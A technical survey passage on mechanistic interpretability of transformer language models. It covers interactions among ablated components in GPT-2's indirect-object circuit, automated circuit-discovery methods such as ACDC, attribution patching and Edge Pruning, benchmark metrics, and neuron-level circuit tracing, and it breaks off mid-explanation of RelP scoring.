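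The induction head 5.5 shows the reverse pattern. Inserting its output into a corrupted run does almost nothing, because the signal is useful only to later heads that are also processing the clean sentence. These effects are averages, and they vary widely between sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across sentences is larger than the magnitude of its mean.

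### From one component to a set

Let Y(C) be the output on the clean sentence when a researcher overwrites every component in a set C with its corrupted value, and let Y(∅) be the output when nothing is overwritten. The theorem by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues states:

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the members M of C. The second runs over every subset T of C with at least two members, and xINT(T) is the cross-interaction of that subset:

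xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T

This is the part of T's joint effect that remains after subtracting its members' separate effects and the cross-interactions of all its smaller subsets. For two components, it reduces to:

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

Two toy cases show what the sign means. In both, the intact model's output is 1, and overwriting both components brings it to 0.

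| | Y(∅) | Y(A) | Y(B) | Y(A, B) | Separate effects | Joint effect | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A and B need each other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |

For the redundant pair, the theorem gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the joint effect comes entirely from the interaction. For the pair that need each other, it gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, where the interaction term is −1 because adding the separate effects counts the same loss twice.

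The signs of xINT are easy to confuse with those of INT, the single-component interaction. If B is the only other component that matters, INT for A is −1 in the redundant case and +1 in the other. The signs are opposite because INT measures how A's effect changes when its surroundings go from corrupted to clean, whereas xINT measures how A's effect changes when B is ablated, a change in the opposite direction.

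Testing pairs may not be enough. Suppose three components are redundant, so that any one of them can keep the output at 1. Overwriting one or two of them has no effect, but overwriting all three brings the output to 0. All pairwise cross-interactions are then 0, and the entire effect comes from the three-way interaction.

Cross-interaction also occurs in a linear model if one component feeds another. Suppose A writes 1, B copies whatever A wrote, and the output is B's value. Overwriting A, B or both with 0 lowers the output by 1 in each case, so xINT is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Separate effects can therefore fail to add up even under the conditions that make INT zero.

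The early MLP blocks of GPT-2 small have both positive and negative cross-interactions. On the greater-than task, mean-ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and mean-ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but mean-ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216, which suggests that each block partly compensates for the loss of the other. MLP 0 had negative cross-interactions with each of the next three blocks, between −0.286 and −0.391, as one would expect if those blocks depend on its output.

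### When removing every head does less damage than removing 26

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues used the same 1,000 sentence pairs to test the indirect-object circuit as a whole. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The smaller ablation caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual sentences do not explain the result.

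Treating the circuit as one unit and the other 118 heads as another gives:

| Term | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Loss from ablating the 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| Loss from ablating the other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| Cross-interaction between the two groups | −2.52 |
| Loss from ablating all 144 heads | 3.68 |

The first three figures add up to 3.67, and the difference of 0.01 is due to rounding. With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads help, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, ablating them raises the logit difference by about 1.08, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name.

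As a result, removing the circuit appears to destroy 129% of the behaviour. If the baseline is the state with all heads ablated, the circuit's necessity is 4.75 / 3.68, or about 1.29, and its faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, or about 0.61. Both of these standard scores come from overwriting many heads at once, so each includes all the interactions among those heads. The 0.61 is not directly comparable with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, because they replaced the heads' outputs with averages, whereas this test used values from a single corrupted sentence.

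### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The toy cases match Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate, in which one input is enough, and AND gate, in which every input is needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a third, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes independently, and applied all three to the edges of a circuit. Each gate consists of a receiver and the components that send to it.

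All three use a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1, and the layer then applies a function m to the sum x of the two outputs. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Gate | Function | Output with both heads | Output with one head | Output with neither | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
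| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x), second head outputs 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gates differ because of where the bend in the ReLU falls. In the AND and OR gates, the sum crosses the bend as heads are removed. In the ADDER gate, the sum stays where the ReLU is linear, so the heads' separate effects add up.

Noising misses senders of OR gates and denoising misses senders of AND gates, but both find every sender of an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore ran both searches on GPT-2 small. They classified edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER.

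The gates also explain why faithfulness and completeness lead to different circuits. The smallest faithful circuit needs all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate, because cutting one edge is enough to disable the gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size therefore tends to discard redundant routes, and which route it keeps can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the search order.

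On the indirect-object task, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. A name mover, for example, needed input from both S-inhibition and induction heads. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

The sorting depends on the two searches returning about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit is too small to include, and the method labels them AND. Chen and colleagues found that circuits from the combined search were more complete than those from noising alone, but not noticeably more faithful.

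Real components often don't match any one gate exactly. On the greater-than task, MLP 1 and MLP 2 have a positive cross-interaction, as in an OR gate, but each also has a substantial effect alone, as in an ADDER. Some relationships fit none of the gates. The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with both negative name movers because the negative name movers do less harm when the S-inhibition heads are missing, not because the heads are redundant. For instance, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62.

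### What changes with the size of the unit

Treating several components as one unit hides the interactions among them. If a researcher groups MLP 1 and MLP 2, the unit's effect is 1.107, and the 0.216 of interaction between them does not appear separately. Splitting the unit reveals the interaction but adds a term to the calculation. Evaluation has a similar trade-off. According to Makou and colleagues, scoring a circuit by its sending components hides differences between circuits with different edges.

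A set of n units has 2ⁿ subsets, and each of the 2ⁿ − n − 1 subsets with at least two members can have a cross-interaction, so the number of terms grows quickly with n. The 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small have 4,083 such terms, which a researcher could measure. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can test neurons exhaustively only within a small, preselected group.

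Using larger units does not remove the problem either. Information can still flow around a larger unit unless the unit includes the entire residual stream at some layer, at every token position. Overwriting all of that avoids interactions, but it replaces one sentence's computation with the other's, so it does not help locate the circuit.

The effect of a single neuron can also be too small to measure reliably. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated MLP neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how much worse it predicted its own reasoning text. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. When single neurons were ranked separately on two halves of the data, the rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.059. For groups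 of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.781.

Mishra also measured the joint effect of each of 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared it with the sum of the members' individual effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, but the joint effect was positive for 90% of them. Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel. That may be true, but each sum combines 100 measurements that are mostly too small to trust, so a small systematic rounding error could also produce the mismatch. The test is better evidence that this set-up could not measure single-neuron effects than that the neurons interact.

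The mismatch also appears between groups of heads, where the effects are large enough to measure. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. In four models, ablating the five strongest induction heads and separately ablating the rest of their larger community had effects that added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole community.

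A researcher who has already chosen a group can measure some interactions with less compute. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure a head's effect twice, first in the intact model and then after ablating the chosen group. They prove that the change equals the sum of the cross-interactions, of every order, that link the head to the group's members. The compute required grows with the number of heads rather than the number of subsets.

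When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers first, this score separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best score from the intact model reached 0.665. When they started with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the accuracy was only about 0.40, so the method depends on starting with the right group. It doesn't provide a way to find that group. Some newer methods, such as the one by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, instead learn which sets are worth testing.

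### Interactions as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue against removing the interaction and ranking components by their pure effects, because the pure ranking has its own failures. On the indirect-object task, noising places all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but the pure ranking leaves out eight of them. Conversely, the four backups that behave most like name movers rank 4 to 12 by pure effect but 15 to 128 under noising.

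They regard the interaction as information about how the model uses a component, not as an error in measuring it. If a component has a large pure effect and a negative interaction, other components probably do similar work. A component with almost no pure effect and a positive interaction depends on the rest of the model being in the right state. They compare this with epidemiology, where researchers study interactions for their own sake. One study linked alcohol to more infections with a stomach bacterium in younger people and fewer in older people, and an average over both groups would have hidden this difference.

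INT measures a head's interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, so it cannot identify which components the head backs up. Of the four backup heads most similar to name movers, three (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have negative interactions with the rest of the model, yet their effects hardly change when the name movers are ablated. The same ablation raises the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, although its single-component interaction is close to zero.

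A positive cross-interaction also does not prove that one component is a backup for another. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference, and a later component reads that signal and subtracts 0.4. Ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 0.6, ablating the later component raises it by 0.4, and ablating both lowers it by 0.6. The cross-interaction is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.4 = +0.4, even though the later component never adds to the logit difference in the head's place.

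*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is of this kind. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They then moved those neurons' activations gradually from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement and measured the contributions of later components. These contributions changed along nearly straight lines, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components tested, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength.

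Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. On this account, the compensating heads were already counteracting the name movers, and ablation only removed the effect they were counteracting. The four-model experiment covered only one true-or-false task and one answer token, so it does not rule out real backups elsewhere.

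Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, so Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues could check their interpretations against that work. They warn that when a function is spread over many components, an interaction will mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

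## Automated search over heads, blocks and edges

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by hand, using repeated rounds of path patching and a theory of the task. Since 2023, researchers have automated much of this search. Many of their methods rank edges instead of components, because edges also show which components pass information to each other.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its input, heads, MLP blocks and output. The number is large because every component can read the outputs of all earlier ones, and because each head has three separate inputs. A head computes its attention weights from the query and key inputs, and takes the information it moves from the value input.

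### Removing edges one by one

The most expensive approach patches every edge. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts from the full model and works back from the output:

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentences and save all activations.
2. Take the component nearest the output and one of its incoming edges. Replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value, leaving all earlier replacements in place.
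3. Compare the next-token probabilities with the full model's, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
4. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, make it permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

ACDC tests each edge in a model from which it has already removed others, so it keeps one of two redundant edges instead of discarding both. The search order determines which one it keeps, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the result in one of their experiments.

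On the greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object task. It missed these when it used logit difference as its measure, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds. On two small programs compiled with Tracr, ACDC did poorly when it ablated with corrupted activations but recovered both circuits perfectly when it ablated with zeros.

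### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate, which they call edge attribution patching (EAP). Write e for what an edge carries on the clean sentence, e′ for what it carries on the corrupted one, and L for the measure of the model's behaviour:

estimated effect = (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

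The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes when e changes slightly. If an edge carries a single number that goes from 5 to 2, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. One backward pass computes the gradients for all edges, so scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of sentences. EAP then keeps the edges whose estimates have the largest absolute values.

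EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but its estimates were not accurate. On a task that involved completing documentation for Python functions, they accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact patching effects and overstated those effects about twofold. Syed and colleagues caution that the hand-found circuits are imperfect, so a match with them is a noisy test.

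A gradient describes only what happens close to the clean run. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), addresses this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two sentences, a technique called integrated gradients. If z and z′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted sentences, the score is:

EAP-IG = (e′ − e) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, measured at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 1, ..., m

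They use m = 5. The OR gate from the previous section shows why this helps. Its output stays at 1 while the sum of the two heads' outputs falls from 2 to 1, so the gradient on the clean sentence is 0 and EAP gives both heads a score of 0. Exact noising of one head at a time also gives 0. If both heads' outputs fall evenly to 0 as the blend moves towards the corrupted sentence, two of the five blends lie where the gradient is 1, so each head gets a score of 0.4 in magnitude. Here the approximation detects a redundancy that exact noising of one head at a time misses.

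Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, although circuits from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than either. EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with reference circuits, even where their faithfulness differed, so they concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

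### Learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as a training problem. They leave the model's weights unchanged and give every edge a mask value z between 0 and 1. Component i then receives

Σ [z(j,i) y(j) + (1 − z(j,i)) y′(j)], summed over all earlier components j

where y(j) is the output of component j in the current run and y′(j) is its output on the corrupted sentence. At z = 1 the edge is intact, and at z = 0 it carries only the corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of edges down towards a target. Random noise during training encourages the masks to settle at 0 or 1, and a cut-off turns any that remain in between into one or the other.

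All the masks change together, so the gradient for one edge depends on which other edges are currently present. EAP instead scores every edge in the intact model. The table compares the three methods on indirect-object sentences from 30 templates. Each circuit leaves out about 96.6% of the edges.

| Method | Time, 400 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
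| ACDC | 11.3 hours | 0.88 | Too slow to run | |
| EAP | 43 seconds | 3.66 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 49 minutes | 0.22 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

The ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of 0.69. The gap between the methods was much smaller on simpler tasks, such as the same problem with a single template.

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, using 32 GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges. Although their accuracies were close to the full model's, each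 circuit gave the same answer as the full model only about 90% of the time.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These early comparisons used different tasks and measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, provides a common test with a public leaderboard and a private test set. Its circuit track covers 12 combinations of model and task. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks a model's components or edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. It counts a component as all of its outgoing edges so that circuits made of components can be compared in size with circuits made of edges.

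The benchmark summarises the faithfulness of these circuits with two metrics. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on that task, including behaviour that lowers its score.

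The two measures treat overshoot, meaning faithfulness above 1, in opposite ways. Three invented rankings show the difference:

| Circuits | Faithfulness up to half the model | Faithfulness above half | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the model at every size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing, then overshoot | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Do nothing below full size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The overshooting circuits have the best CPR and the worst CMD.

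As of September 2026, the leader on CPR was Matryoshka Attribution, a mask-learning method by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Edge Pruning needs a separate training run for each circuit size, whereas this method learns one ranking for all sizes:

1. Give every component a score, starting at 0.
2. Pick a random budget k, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
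3. Turn the scores into soft masks, shifting them all by the same amount so that the masks add up to k.
4. Run the clean sentence with each component's output blended with its corrupted value according to its mask.
5. Adjust the scores to improve the result, then repeat with a new budget.

A component's mask can only rise as the budget grows, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The method is closely related to the gradient methods, since after one step of plain gradient descent its scores equal, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further training can correct these scores.

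Its average score on the private test was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so both results overshoot substantially. The training objective encourages overshooting because it maximises the logit difference instead of matching the full model's value.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for allowing overshoot at some sizes to offset poor faithfulness at others. They also note that large circuits dominate the score. A random ranking scores about 0.25 merely because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to the whole. They propose a different measure, compactness, which is how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size so that small circuits count for more. On compactness, their method beat integrated gradients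 with some kinds of component and scored slightly below it with others.

Methods rank differently on CMD. Arora, Wu and colleagues report that RelP, which changes the rules for computing gradients, had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. They took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's original paper, so the comparison does not include Matryoshka Attribution.

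Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. A method that ranks components by the magnitude of their effects adds these harmful components to the circuit early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and raises its CMD. The full model also contains them, but a small circuit may include them without the helpful components that normally outweigh them.

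### Scoring sets of heads

Mask learning evaluates many components at once by keeping some and corrupting the rest. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues instead corrupt a set of heads and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Their method has two parts, which researchers can use separately.

One part, witness pinning, prevents other heads from compensating. It comes from a standard puzzle about causes, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so removing her throw seems to have no effect. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact.

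In a model, the researcher patches a set M with corrupted values and holds some later components W, the witnesses, at their clean values. All other components recompute as usual. The effect is then:

NIE(M; W) = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

Averaging this effect over random choices of witnesses gives the scores described earlier, in which the primary name movers overtake their backups.

The other part, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to test:

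1. Give each head a number that controls how likely the method is to select it. All start equal.
2. Draw several sets of k heads, favouring those with higher numbers.
3. Patch each set into clean runs, with or without witnesses, and measure the fall in logit difference.
4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that make the fall larger.
5. Reduce k in stages and continue. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard sizes are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7.
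6. Rank the heads by the gradients collected during training, after limiting the influence of any one step.

Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are missing, and the smaller sets then help distinguish the individual heads in the large sets. The number of runs is fixed in advance and does not grow with the number of heads.

### Kill, net and the circuit recognition score

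Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues judge a circuit by three measures. The first is faithfulness. *Kill* is the circuit's necessity as defined earlier, with all candidate heads patched as the baseline. *Net* subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose patching a circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others. The negative value counts as 0, so the average damage to the other tasks is 0.1 and the net is 0.8. A circuit made of heads that every task depends on could have the same kill but a net near 0.

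The circuit recognition score (CRS) averages any of these measures over circuit sizes. It uses a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count for more, and it caps values at 1, so overshooting doesn't raise the score. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while a second recovered none of it until the circuit included about 1% of the heads, and then overshot. The second ranking scored higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and slightly better on CMD, but the first scored higher on CRS (0.76 to 0.59).

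### Results on fifteen model–task pairs

The main experiments cover GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks each: indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and keeping track of which object is in which box. The table gives the average CRS for each measure, and the lowest CRS for net across the 15 model–task pairs. "Signed" rankings put the most helpful heads first, whereas rankings by magnitude mix helpful and harmful heads.

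| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact per-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Exact per-head patching, by magnitude | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
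| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner leads signed per-head patching by only 0.01 on kill and net, and the two tie on faithfulness. Ranking heads by signed effect instead of magnitude matters much more, raising exact patching's kill from 0.56 to 0.64. The tuned version of JuntaLearner leads by more, partly because the researchers chose its settings from 24 to 76 candidates per pair using the same scores that the table reports.

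Net separates the methods more clearly than the other measures do. On Qwen3-1.7B, signed EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill in four of the five tasks, but its net was negative in three because it kept choosing the same heads for different tasks. Matryoshka Attribution was better than the standard JuntaLearner setting on faithfulness in 8 of the 15 pairs and worse on kill in 12, probably because its training objective corrupts everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner's corrupts the circuit itself.

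JuntaLearner's speed is a clearer advantage on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. On its slowest task there, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching of all 1,024 heads. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching, which takes only seconds or minutes.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues also ran JuntaLearner once, without tuning, on the 12 MIB combinations. Its average CMD was about 0.24, compared with about 0.92 for the circuits that Arora, Acharya and colleagues released. The released circuits had a higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. But they also recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes, so they had a higher CRS for faithfulness, which gives no credit for overshoot.

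### How much the sets and the pinning contribute

To see which parts of the method mattered, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 572 training runs with different settings. Starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better predicted scores than training on single heads throughout, for all three measures on all three models. They call this the clearest sign that sets matter, but the evidence is weak because each of the nine differences was smaller than one standard deviation of its own estimate.

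Pinning all eligible witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. The three standard settings pin no witnesses, so the near-tie with exact patching is not evidence about the effect of pinning. Pinning lowered the scores on GPT-2 small even though it ranked the primary name movers ahead of the backups. One possible reason is that the kill and faithfulness tests let every other head recompute, so backups that are ranked low can take over when the top heads are removed.

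### Finding backups for a known group

Gong and colleagues use conditional co-ablation for a narrower purpose, to find which heads take over when a particular group is ablated. The method compares each head's effect before and after the group is ablated, and it recovers the documented backups of the name movers well. They also prove that some comparison of this kind is necessary, because a backup that does nothing in the intact model can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head. No score based on those measures can distinguish the two.

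The method measures changes in the whole output distribution, so it does not require a known right answer. Comparing the two states seems to matter more than exactly how each one is measured. A gradient approximation that made the same comparison separated the backups almost as well (accuracy 0.938 versus 0.941).

To test further whether the selected heads compensate for the ablation, the researchers ablated the three name movers while holding eight other heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not increase their contribution. Holding the method's top eight heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, and holding the documented backups lowered it by 0.57. Holding the eight heads with the largest effects after the ablation, regardless of their effects before, lowered the logit difference by only 0.03.

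Evidence on whether the circuit is complete is less clear. Gong and colleagues measured how far a circuit's response to losing the name movers differs from the full model's. The gap was 0.47 without the backups, and adding the method's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24. But adding the heads with the largest effects after the ablation reduced it further, to 0.18, even though these heads had failed the other test. A small gap is therefore not enough to identify the backups.

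The gains are modest outside the indirect-object circuit. Across 12 tests on four groups of heads, the score's average rank correlation with measured compensation was 0.12. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the selected induction heads to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

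Joint scoring can reveal backups that single scores miss if the researcher supplies the right group. For ranking heads without a supplied group, it has so far roughly matched exact one-at-a-time patching, while using less compute on the largest model.

The main experiments in both studies cover only attention heads. On MIB, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues included MLP blocks when they measured faithfulness but not when they measured kill and net, because patching the first MLP block of GPT-2 small destroys performance on every task and would have made those two measures uninformative. The omission is important because Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with theirs mainly about MLP blocks and much less about heads.

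## Tracing circuits neuron by neuron

Most automated searches treat an MLP block as a single unit, although one block of Llama-3.1-8B contains 14,336 neurons. For several years, researchers who wanted a smaller unit mostly used features learned by a separate network rather than neurons. In 2026, Arora and colleagues challenged this practice by showing that about 200 neurons can account for a simple grammatical behaviour.

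### Why researchers avoided neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret, as Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recounts in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

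The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts. Concept A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). The three directions are as far apart as possible, so later layers can identify the concept if only one is present at a time. But all three concepts change the first neuron's value, and that value alone cannot distinguish B from C. If large models work this way, a circuit made of neurons would need many neurons for each concept, and each neuron would also represent unrelated concepts.

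*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2022) used gradients to find a few MLP neurons linked to each of many facts in BERT, an earlier language model. Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less probable, and amplifying them made it more probable. Niu and colleagues (2024) objected that the same method also finds neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun. They concluded that the neurons store patterns of word use, which need not amount to knowledge of a fact.

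### Learned features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo superposition. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them 0, and then approximately rebuilds the vector from that list. Each number is the strength of one feature, which has its own direction in activation space. The difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one is called the error term.

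In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from such features because they considered both heads and neurons too hard to interpret. They also made a classifier generalise better by ablating the features that contributed to its decisions but that a person judged irrelevant to the task.

A transcoder is trained to approximate an MLP block's computation, so its features can stand in for the block's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later blocks, to draw attribution graphs. These graphs show how the input tokens, active features and output logits influence one another on a particular prompt. In a companion study, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude Haiku. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their graph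 had one group of features for Texas and another for outputting "Austin".

These studies assumed that neurons would give worse circuits. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran their gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of transcoder features, so nobody knew how much the learned features helped.

### The subject–verb agreement benchmark

Arora and colleagues made the comparison on four agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used for SAE features. Each example pairs two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.

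| Task | Original sentence | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents (are) | The parent (is) |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars (have) | The secretary near the cars (has) |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers (like) | The athlete that the manager (likes) |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like (does) | The athletes that the managers like (do) |

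For each task, they used 300 pairs to rank the units of Llama-3.1-8B by attribution and kept the top k as the circuit. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness and completeness on another 40 pairs. They replaced each unit outside the circuit with its mean and scored the model by the logit difference between the two verb forms. They did this separately for several kinds of unit, including MLP neurons, coordinates of the MLP's output, and SAE features.

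Earlier circuit studies had compared SAE features with coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the down projection. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations before that projection, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller at similar scores. They found the same difference in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Much of the apparent advantage of SAE features had therefore come from comparing them with the wrong coordinates.

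The attribution scores suggest why. A few hidden activations scored much higher than the rest, so they accounted for most of the effect. They were also spread fairly evenly across the layers, whereas almost all the top MLP output coordinates were in the last two layers.

### How RelP scores a neuron

The first comparison used integrated gradients. In this version, the method blends the neurons' activations on the two sentences instead of blending the sentences themselves. If v(x) is a neuron's activation on the original sentence, v(x′) its activation on the changed one, and m the logit difference, the score is:

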